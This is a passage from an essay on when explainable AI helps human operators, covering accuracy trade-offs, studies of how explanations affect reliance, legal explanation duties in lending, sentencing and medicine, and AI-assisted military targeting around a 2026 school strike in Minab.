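*XNNTab* (2025) compares opaque and interpretable models on seven tabular datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost, a widely used opaque method based on boosted trees, scored highest on six. The best interpretable model beat XGBoost or came within 0.02 of it on all but one dataset, where it trailed by 0.064. But that model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network tested by its inventors, and an operator may find it harder to follow than a short decision tree. Older interpretable models were less dependable. A single decision tree trailed XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.19, and logistic regression,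 which adds up weighted variables, trailed by 0.015 to 0.616.

Which interpretable model an organisation tries matters a great deal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, two methods usually performed best: explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was reliably best. Most recommendations that operators receive are of this second kind (flag or don't flag, grant or refuse), so a developer who gets poor results from one simple model hasn't shown that interpretability reduces accuracy. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque models, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off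 between interpretability and accuracy. They also found that especially compact models took much longer to train, which delays the developer but not the operator.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two other studies of the trade-off. Johansson and colleagues found that opaque combinations of models were more accurate on 16 biological and pharmaceutical classification tasks, but that using an interpretable model reduced accuracy only to a limited extent. A study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off, but it also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, which is a problem for Rudin's side as well. On tabular data, then, the loss of accuracy is often small, but a buyer has to measure it for the specific task.

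### Images and text

The graph is probably a better guide for images and text. Deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, and an additive model needs variables that are meaningful on their own, such as income. A model that scored each pixel of drone footage separately would be easy to read but of little use, because the brightness of one pixel isn't meaningful on its own. Words also depend on context, since "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

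A compromise is to let a deep network count objects in the footage and then apply a readable rule to the counts, such as the invented one that gave two points for each man and one for each cylinder. The counting would remain opaque, but the analyst could check it by counting the men herself. This works only if the rule uses things people can see, and such a rule may miss patterns that made the opaque system accurate.

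Explanation methods can also make an image classifier more accurate. Turek's slides describe Guided Zoom, a technique from Berkeley that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The classifier remains as opaque as before, so an operator gets more accurate recommendations but not necessarily a better explanation to give others.

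### What operators do with explanations

The accuracy of a decision depends on the operator as well as the system, because the operator can follow the system or overrule it. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers give everyone the same predictions and show explanations only to some. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, but only a little better than people who had AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (important features, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

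A small average effect can hide real benefits in some tasks and harm in others. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports favorable results, and DARPA's user studies found partly favorable ones. The DARPA studies had 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of whom worked under researchers' supervision. According to Turek's summary, people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

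That last lesson would matter most to an operator, but the slides give no effect sizes. They also report that radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain a classifier for collapsed lungs could predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is a reason to be cautious about what "understanding the system" means.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested explanations in a task where someone might well demand reasons. They asked 559 online workers to estimate how likely real American defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each worker rated 30 defendants. Some saw only a profile of the defendant, others also saw a model's risk score, and the rest saw the score with one of four explanations. If *f* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1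 for a defendant who reoffended and 0 for one who did not, each prediction earned

1 − (*f* − *o*)²

The model alone averaged 0.80. The last column below shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each kind of help closed.

| What participants saw besides the profile | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all the features that raised or lowered it | 0.76 | 54% |
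| Score and the strongest feature in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change only three features | 0.74 | 38% |

People did better with any of the explanations than with no help, but no explanation was better than the score alone. When the model was wrong, people who saw the counterfactuals that could change any feature did better than those who saw only the score. They did no better overall, probably because they lost as much by departing from the model when it was right.

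As a side effect, those counterfactuals widened a racial gap in how participants adjusted the model's scores. Participants in every group adjusted scores further downwards for black defendants than for white ones, but the difference was 0.15 points on a ten-point scale among people who saw only the score and 0.59 among people who saw these counterfactuals. One participant reported tending to lower the algorithm's scores for black defendants because they assumed it had absorbed some systemic racism, a correction that a judge would also have to defend.

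Explanations may also make people trust a system more than it deserves. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They could change their judgment after seeing the AI's answer, and about half also saw which features had influenced it. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time. They counted how often people corrected a wrong answer by following the AI and how often they abandoned a right one.

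Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning right answers, but not significantly with correcting wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on the AI without making people better at judging when to rely on it.

Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They varied the explanation but only measured transparency, trust and responsibility, which may have influenced each other. Overall, perceived transparency was associated about as strongly with corrections (0.174) as with abandoned right answers (0.173). The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and abandoning right answers was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The finding about responsibility is still worrying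 for operators, because the people they answer to are unlikely to accept that the software was responsible.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. The 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants and saw an algorithm's rating of how suitable each applicant was. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of the features behind each rating. The charts should have exposed the errors. One showed that an applicant's final grade had counted strongly against them, although the CV gave an above-average grade.

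Participants noticed that something was wrong, moving an average of 27 points away from the inaccurate ratings, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than those who didn't, although they felt they understood the algorithm better. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite and found this effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it. An auditor could use the same chart to prove that the rating was wrong, and ask why the recruiter didn't correct it when she had the chart on her screen.

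These results contradict Turek's lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that different decisions may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors.

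In *Humans in XAI* (Lammert, Richter and colleagues, 2024), 742 people chose between lotteries with advice from a software agent. A guided explanation made them rely on the advice more than a fully transparent one did. A vendor could therefore increase reliance by rewording the explanation, without improving the advice.

### A worked example

Whether an explaining system leaves fewer errors depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

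(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *aw*

This is Buijsman's sum for correct decisions, turned round to count errors. Suppose that an opaque system is right 94 percent of the time and that its operators catch 20 percent of its errors. A system that explains itself is right 91 percent of the time. With either system, operators wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct outputs. All of these figures are invented. In 10,000 cases the results would be:

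| System | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, 20% of errors caught | 600 | 120 | 480 | 94 | 574 (5.74%) |
| Explaining, 50% caught | 900 | 450 | 450 | 91 | 541 (5.41%) |
| Explaining, 30% caught | 900 | 270 | 630 | 91 | 721 (7.21%) |

The two systems break even when operators catch about 46 percent of the explaining system's errors. That is more than twice the rate assumed for the opaque system, and the experiments give little reason to expect such an increase. If explanations make wrong outputs more convincing, as they apparently did for Hunsicker's participants, *c* may even fall.

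The result is also very sensitive to *w*, the share of correct outputs that operators overturn, because there are about ten times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. Even if operators of the explaining system catch half of its errors, the advantage disappears if the explanations make them suspicious enough to overturn 1.4 percent of the correct outputs instead of 1 percent. Studies that report only how many errors people caught can easily miss this.

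Adding a post-hoc explanation to the opaque system avoids the loss of accuracy. If the system's accuracy (*a*) stays at 94 percent and operators wrongly override 1 percent of its correct outputs (*w*), raising the share of errors they catch (*c*) from 20 to 30 percent reduces the final error rate to 5.14 percent. This is lower than the explaining system's final error rate when operators catch half of its errors. But operators would then depend on the fidelity of the explanation, which they usually cannot check.

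The comparison also depends on review time. If reviewing a case takes one minute with the opaque system and four with the explaining one, 10,000 cases take about 167 hours with the first and 667 with the second. In the favourable scenario, the organisation spends 500 more hours to avoid 33 errors, or about 15 hours per error. That is little time to prevent an innocent person from being jailed, but far too much to prevent a misfiled invoice. If staff have only 167 hours, three-quarters of the cases will get no review with the explaining system. Units that must make targeting decisions quickly may not have four minutes per case.

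The comparison is also unfair to the opaque system, since its operators could spend four minutes on a case too. If they used the extra three minutes to examine the evidence itself and caught 40 percent of the errors, the final error rate would be 4.54 percent, the lowest so far. A trial of an explaining system should give the comparison group the same time per case. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of extra time for the effect of the explanation.

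### The value of being able to answer

The formula treats all wrong decisions alike, whether or not the operator can explain them. It also leaves out the value of explaining a correct decision to someone who lost out because of it. Anyone who prefers the system that gives explanations, even when operators catch only 30 percent of its errors, has to argue that better explanations justify 147 more wrong decisions in every 10,000.

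An explainable system may sometimes be worth using even if it makes more errors than an opaque one. Suppose it makes about five errors for every four the opaque system makes. If explanations enabled the people affected to get about one in five of its errors reversed, and nobody could get the opaque system's errors reversed, both systems would leave the same number uncorrected. This example illustrates Buijsman's argument about complaints, which applies better to refused loans than to roadside shootings, which nobody can reverse. The example also assumes that people affected by the opaque system have no other grounds for a successful complaint, although a wrong address or a missing document may be enough.

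Explanations don't automatically make operators better able to justify their decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how well they could explain how they had arrived at their predictions, and explanations of the model did not raise these ratings. Participants who found the explanation more useful also said they were better able to explain themselves, but only in the group that saw the strongest feature in each direction. These are self-ratings, and an audience might have judged differently. Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy, since their confidence was not related to it in any group.

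The value that the formula leaves out is real, but researchers have largely not measured it. They could measure it by having participants defend their decisions to someone who knows the evidence and rates their answers.

### What to provide, and when

An organisation has options between explaining everything and explaining nothing. The designs below differ in what the operator receives and when.

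| Design | What the operator gets, and when | Main cost | What she can tell her audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The actual computation, before and after every decision | Often a little accuracy on tabular data, probably more on images and text | How the system reached its output |
| Explanation with every output | A post-hoc explanation, before every decision | Reading time in every case, and perhaps too much trust in wrong outputs | What the explanation said, if it was faithful |
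| Explanation on request | A post-hoc explanation, if she opens it | Reading time in the cases she picks | What it said, or why she didn't look |
| Explanation on disagreement | A post-hoc explanation, if the system contradicts a judgement that she has already recorded | Time for a first judgement in every case, plus reading time when they disagree | Her own reasons, and why she kept or changed her view |
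| Reconstruction afterwards | Nothing when she decides, but an analysis if someone questions the decision | Storage, and investigators' time | What she knew then, with the system's part added later |

For tabular data, an interpretable model is the sensible first choice because it often loses little accuracy, if any, and its explanation is exact. Billa and colleagues distinguish interpretable models that a person can work through from start to finish, such as a short decision tree, from those whose parts a person can inspect separately, such as an explainable boosting machine. An operator could take a court through the whole decision if the model were a short tree. She could also show how much each fact contributed to a boosting machine's result, but would probably need a computer to calculate the total.

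Most experiments test designs that show an explanation with every output, and the results give little reason to make this the default. Showing explanations only on request saves time, but it depends on operators wanting to see them, and most participants in Chan's loan experiment did not. An organisation that provides explanations on request should at least require operators to open them when serious harm is possible.

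Giving an explanation when the operator and the system disagree fits Baum and colleagues' argument that an operator most needs the system's reasons when her own reasons point the other way. This approach also has people record an independent judgement before they see an explanation, a safeguard that Matschak and colleagues recommend.

As a rough calculation, suppose an analyst judges each case on her own, then reviews only those where she disagrees with the system. Her first judgement is right 85 percent of the time, the system is right 94 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 yes-or-no cases, she would disagree with 510 of the system's 600 errors and 1,410 of its correct outputs. If each first judgement takes one minute and each review three more, the work would take about 263 hours, compared with 667 hours if she spent four minutes on every case.

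She would still have to decide who was right in 1,920 disagreements. If she always deferred to the system, she would decide 73 percent of them correctly and end up with the system's 600 errors. To match the 574 errors in the first row of the earlier table, she would need to decide about 75 percent correctly. Even a slightly helpful explanation would therefore be worth having, and a misleading one could easily make things worse. The 90 errors that she and the system share would go through without any explanation. There would be more of these in practice, because a van that looks suspicious to the software may look suspicious to her for the same reasons.

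Explanations that appear only on request or only after a disagreement need testing before anyone relies on them. Gunning and Aha describe an evaluation plan that compared full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, but it did not include either of these designs.

Reconstruction can be combined with any of the other designs, and the time it takes depends on how many decisions people question. If they question one in 200 and each analysis takes four hours, 10,000 decisions require 200 hours of analysis. But reconstruction does not change *c* for the decisions under review, because the analysis comes after the operator has decided.

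## What patients, applicants, courts and regulators accept as an account

Whether an explanation is worth producing also depends on what the operator must tell people afterwards. A loan officer may think that a system's error rate justifies a refusal, but the law may entitle the applicant to a more specific reason. A judge may have to give grounds that don't depend on the system.

### What the law requires of lenders

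An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so telling her the score would have made the refusal more puzzling. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency had not provided it, and another Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

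The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

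The word "actually" is a problem for post-hoc explanations drawn from a simpler model that only imitates the agency's system.

A case can fall under these rules even when a human makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer who nearly always follows an outside score therefore needs to be able to get an explanation from the agency that produced it.

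Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on an AI output can also ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Cobalt, these include recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, while AI in medical devices comes under a different annex. Many patients therefore can't rely on Article 86.

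An organisation could explain the system's role without knowing how the model works. It could say, for instance, that the system ranked the applications and an officer read the top 50. But if the officer simply followed the ranking, she probably could not give the main elements of her decision without the system's reasons.

It is less clear when this right starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a lender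 could argue that no system counts as high-risk until they apply. A lender that ignores requests until December 2027 risks having that argument rejected.

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, they must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a rather uninformative reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

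The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

### From a risk score to a refusal letter

Suppose a man applies for a $10,000 loan to repair his roof. The bank's opaque model puts his risk of default at 14 percent, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 percent. An attribution method divides the risk among five factors. It compares him either with the average applicant, whose risk is 6 percent, or with a typical applicant who just passes, at 10 percent. The figures are invented, and each factor's contribution is in percentage points.

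| Factor | His figure | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with one who just passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 82% | +4 | +1 |
| Age of newest credit account | 2 months | +3 | +3 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | +1 | +1 |
| Income | $52,000 | −2 | −3 |
| Starting risk | | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | 14 | 14 |

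The main reason for the refusal is his card use if he is compared with the average applicant, but his new account if he is compared with people who just pass. Those people also use much of their card limits and earn less than average. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons. The second is probably more useful to him, since he wants to know why he failed when others passed, but the operator still has to know which baseline the software used.

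He can't tell from either column what to do. In the second, card use contributes only 1 point, yet paying his balances down to the average of 30 percent would take 4 points off his risk and get him the loan. Card use looks like a minor reason only because people who barely pass also have high balances. He also can't assume that paying down half as much would take off 2 points, because a real model's output may change in jumps. The bank has to run the model again with different figures to find out. Suppose it does, and also finds that his risk would fall to 9 percent if he opened no accounts and made no applications for six months.

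The officer could then write:

> We have refused your application for a $10,000 loan. Our scoring system put your risk of default at 14 percent, and we do not lend above 10 percent. The main reasons were the credit account you opened two months ago and your five applications for credit in the past six months. Both come from your credit file as of 3 March. A loan officer confirmed your income but had no authority to approve a loan above the 10 percent limit. Under our present rules, you would qualify if you reduced your card balances from 82 to 30 percent of your credit limits, or if you opened no accounts and made no applications for six months, as long as nothing else changed. If you tell us that any of these figures is wrong, a different officer will review the decision.

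An American lender that had to give only its reasons could stop after the third sentence. The sentence about the officer describes the system's role, as Article 86 requires, but it also shows that she had no real decision to make, so the refusal would probably count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling. The sentence on how to qualify follows the Court of Justice's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result. Most participants in Chan's loan experiment never opened the system's explanation, and an officer who hadn't opened it either could have written little of this.

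Suppose the man replies that the "new account" is a replacement for a lost card, which his credit file wrongly lists as new. He could spot this only because the letter mentioned a particular account and not just "credit history". Correcting the file removes 3 points, but at 11 percent he is still refused. He now knows that he is one point over the limit, though, and can ask the second officer whether anything else about his finances justifies an exception.

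The letter doesn't show that 10 percent is a sensible limit, or that people whom the model rates at 14 percent default that often. A regulator who suspected that the system disadvantaged an ethnic group would also learn very little from one letter, and would need the scores, decisions and repayment records of many applicants to investigate.

### Judges who use a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin required judges who consider a risk score to explain the other factors that independently support their sentence. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the information that went into the score, but held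 that a risk score must not determine a sentence. Reports containing such scores must also warn judges about the scores' limits, including the secrecy of the formula.

This lets a judge give a full account without knowing how the tool works. But the same facts can usually support a range of sentences. If the offence and the criminal record would justify anything from three to seven years, and the judge went from four to six because of the risk score, she can truthfully cite the offence and the record and still leave out the reason for the extra two years. She could guard against this by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the risk report, then explaining any change.

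*Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian prototype that suggests to judges, with its reasons, how much to reduce the rent of a business that lost income during the Covid-19 lockdowns. Thirty judges supplied 557 decisions on invented cases, and the model learned to predict them with an average error of about 11 percentage points. According to an attribution method, the share of income the tenant had lost, the support received and the monthly rent together contributed more than 71 percent of the prediction.

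Parton and colleagues insist that such explanations do not replace the judge's duty to justify the decision. They are right, because a landlord who learns that the tenant's lost income counted most still doesn't know why a 30 percent cut is fairer than a 20 percent one. In their survey of 138 people with legal training, judges rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 4.25 out of 5, while law students rated it at 3.50. The ratings cover one invented case, and no landlord or tenant challenged the result.

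### What clinicians want to be able to justify

Clinicians can often examine the patient themselves, which may make them more tolerant of poor explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care in 2024 and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's condition will set off the hospital's warning system. Two explanation methods gave different factors for the same alert, and in one case only one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the top factor.

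The clinicians were not very concerned about this, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't great, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. The clinicians valued explanations more in complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them most.

This attitude makes sense for someone deciding whether to go to a patient's bedside. But every alert in the exercise was correct, none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool at work, and nobody had to explain an alert to a family. A nurse who repeated the wrong factor to a relative would give a false account of a correct alert. Colleagues may ask for an account too. One junior doctor predicted that clinical teams would use such tools as "bargaining chips" with each other, because people trust data in black and white more than gut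 feeling. A doctor who overrules an alert may therefore need better reasons than one who follows it.

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, between March and September 2025. They showed participants a mock-up that rated patients' risk of viral failure (when treatment stops controlling the virus) and listed the factors behind it. They report that participants felt unable to justify acting on an output without some insight into how the system had calculated it.

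One clinician would open the explanation only if the system's rating differed from their own. Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern, which supports explaining disagreements, but they quote only this clinician to illustrate it. Others wanted a breakdown of the risk whether or not they disagreed, hoping to learn what to fix. One imagined a patient with a 67 percent risk, 15 percent of which came from homelessness, and suggested asking a social worker to find him housing.

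Finding him housing may well be a good idea, but the breakdown doesn't show that it would reduce his risk by that share. This is a harder problem than the loan applicant's, because the bank makes its decision with the model, so running the model again shows what would get the applicant a loan. Running the HIV model again would show only that its prediction had changed. The clinician would need evidence about how housing affects people like him before promising that he would do better.

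The clinician who preferred explanations for disagreements also asked how old the data were, because a note about drug use dated 2022 might come from 2020. A doctor who cited the note to the patient as a current reason for a decision could be wrong and insult him.

Clinicians also need permission to disagree with an AI system. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 nurses in Shanghai who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses who thought the system's explanations were good viewed using it more favourably (a standardised coefficient of 0.385). So did nurses who felt able to question or override it without blame (0.401). The survey can't show what caused these attitudes. But a nurse who fears punishment for overriding the system can't honestly tell a patient that the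 decision was hers, however good the explanation is.

*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a British pilot survey of 42 people, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals, on what guidance for health professionals should contain. Thirty-seven rated it essential or important that professionals can justify using an AI recommendation, and 34 said the same of keeping adequate records. Fewer (28) gave those ratings to the principle that professionals can be praised or blamed for the outcome of using AI. These respondents therefore cared more about professionals justifying their decisions than about praising or blaming them for the results, but the group was too small and self-selected to represent the public.

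One respondent wanted a written record of the reasons for each decision and staff who could answer detailed questions if something went wrong. Another thought it unreasonable to expect professionals to fully understand how an AI works. The doctor who explained her sepsis treatment by citing error rates and her own checks could probably have satisfied both if she had also kept notes.

### What members of the public expect

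*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) shows more fully what people want an explanation for. Researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. Participants discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement. For each topic, they chose among three systems that differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered explanations, appeals or oversight.

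Many participants wanted explanations as a basis for an appeal. Others wanted to know how to improve their credit score, even if they did not dispute the decision. Some German participants feared that if every employer used the same system, a rejected applicant would be rejected everywhere and never find out why. An accuracy of 95 percent did not reassure people who imagined themselves among the other 5 percent.

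Not everyone put explanations first. One American preferred the most accurate credit system, even though it gave no reasons, because she did not expect to understand them and could still appeal the score and discuss it with someone. Several people saw no need for an explanation of a simple decision, such as a fine for driving through a red light. Woodruff and colleagues also cite earlier British citizens' juries, which put accuracy above explanations in healthcare but not in the other situations they considered.

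Participants also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. The man with the leaking roof got a clear explanation, but he couldn't negotiate because the officer couldn't approve anything above the limit. If a bank improved its letters but left its officers without discretion, it would disappoint people who wanted a person to consider their circumstances.

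The workshops took place before most people had used a chatbot, and the researchers deliberately exaggerated some trade-offs. Participants were also imagining a refusal, and someone who has just been refused a job or a loan may judge an explanation differently.

### Where these audiences want different things

An intensive care nurse can tolerate a wrong explanation of a correct alert because she checks the patient herself. A rejected loan applicant may have nothing to check except the reasons in the lender's letter, and an American lender can't legally give a false reason, even for a sensible refusal. A lender could therefore break the law by using an explanation method that is good enough for a hospital ward.

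Courts also differ in how much of the system they want the account to cover. *Loomis* requires an operator to be able to support her decision without the score, while the Court of Justice requires her to explain how the system used a person's data to produce it. An operator who can meet one requirement may be unable to meet the other.

Patients differ in what they want to be told about AI. In Smith and Ives's survey, 32 of the 42 respondents thought it essential or important that patients know when clinicians use AI, but only 26 said the same about obtaining consent first. Some saw AI as one more clinical tool, which staff need not mention every time. One respondent with a chronic illness wanted to know who had made the system and whether it had caused safety problems. A doctor can ask patients what they want to know, which isn't possible with a standard letter.

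The applicant and the regulator may want incompatible explanations. The applicant wants to know exactly what would get him the loan. But if the bank tells every applicant that using 30 percent of their card limit is low enough to qualify, some will move their debts elsewhere for a month, and low card use will become a poorer sign that someone can repay. A regulator concerned with accurate lending might prefer a vaguer letter, which would leave honest applicants guessing how much they have to repay to qualify.

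## Military targeting and intelligence analysis

An air strike can't be undone, so a commander who approves one needs an adequate justification beforehand, and he may have to give it to several audiences. His superiors want to know whether he followed his orders and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise on whether the target is lawful. If civilians die, investigators, usually from the same armed forces, try to find out what he and his staff knew. Legislators ask whether it could happen again. The public and the victims' families ask why the missile hit that building, and they usually have the least power to get an answer.

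On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces had used AI to help prepare their targets. According to press reports, the main error was an outdated database entry, not a fault in a model. The case is therefore a good test of whether explaining an AI system's output helps when the output rests on false information.

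### What the law requires of a commander

A commander can be wrong about the facts without violating the law of armed conflict. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had ordered the destruction because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, but the judges assessed his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time. Lawyers still use this standard, which protects only honest and reasonable mistakes. A commander must make reasonable use of the information he has and take feasible precautions, which can include getting more information.

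Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. If they doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

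A commander can meet these duties without understanding an algorithm. But if he relies on an AI recommendation, he can't show that he used the information reasonably unless he knows some facts about it:

- where the information came from
- how old it is
- how confident his staff are in it, and on what grounds
- what else the evidence could mean, and what other targets, times or weapons he could choose
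- what a person has checked

Much of this information has to come from intelligence analysts, like the one David Gunning of DARPA recalled, who worried about signing recommendations. If an analyst passes on the system's label without its source and date, the commander can't add them later.

### The case for speed

A mobile missile launcher may be gone before staff finish an hour's analysis, and the missile it fires may kill people a faster decision would have saved. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI helped his personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority, according to The New Indian Express. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the bolder claim that advanced AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or even days.

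AI may also recommend things that no human would have thought of. For example, a system might combine data on fuel deliveries, radio traffic and vehicle movements to identify a seemingly ordinary warehouse as a command post. One argument against demanding a familiar chain of reasons is that commanders would then accept only recommendations their own staff could have reached, and would lose much of the system's benefit.

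A commander has the fewest reasons of his own for acting on an AI system's recommendation when it is unexpected. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Australia's defence science agency published in 2021, sets out five questions about an AI system: who is responsible for it, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully and how they record its actions. A commander who could say only that the system had found a pattern would answer most of these questions poorly. He could instead use the recommendation to decide where to look next, for example by sending a drone to watch a warehouse the system has flagged. This keeps most of the recommendation's benefit if there is time for a second look.

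An operator who can't check a recommendation himself has to rely on the system's record in similar cases, which is hard to establish in war. Military Times reported that Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked at a congressional hearing in September 2026 how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, although this doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

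German work on military AI suggests traceability as a more modest requirement than a full explanation. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a working group on the responsible use of technology in a planned European combat air system. The group applied an EU checklist for trustworthy AI that treats traceability and explainability as separate requirements. In reconnaissance, traceability would let an analyst follow a symbol on the map back to the sensor, the date of the image, the software version and anyone who had changed the label. She could do this without knowing why the network recognised a vehicle as a launcher. Tracing a symbol this way also takes little time when the system records these details automatically.

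Speed matters much less when the target is a building than when it is a launcher. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the office of the Pentagon's general counsel, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, when there is no time to plan. US forces may have had to carry out the opening strikes quickly to hit many sites at once, before Iran could respond, but that would justify rushed preparation only if they couldn't postpone the attack.

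### How a school became a target

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, so most of what the public knows about the preparations comes from anonymous officials. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

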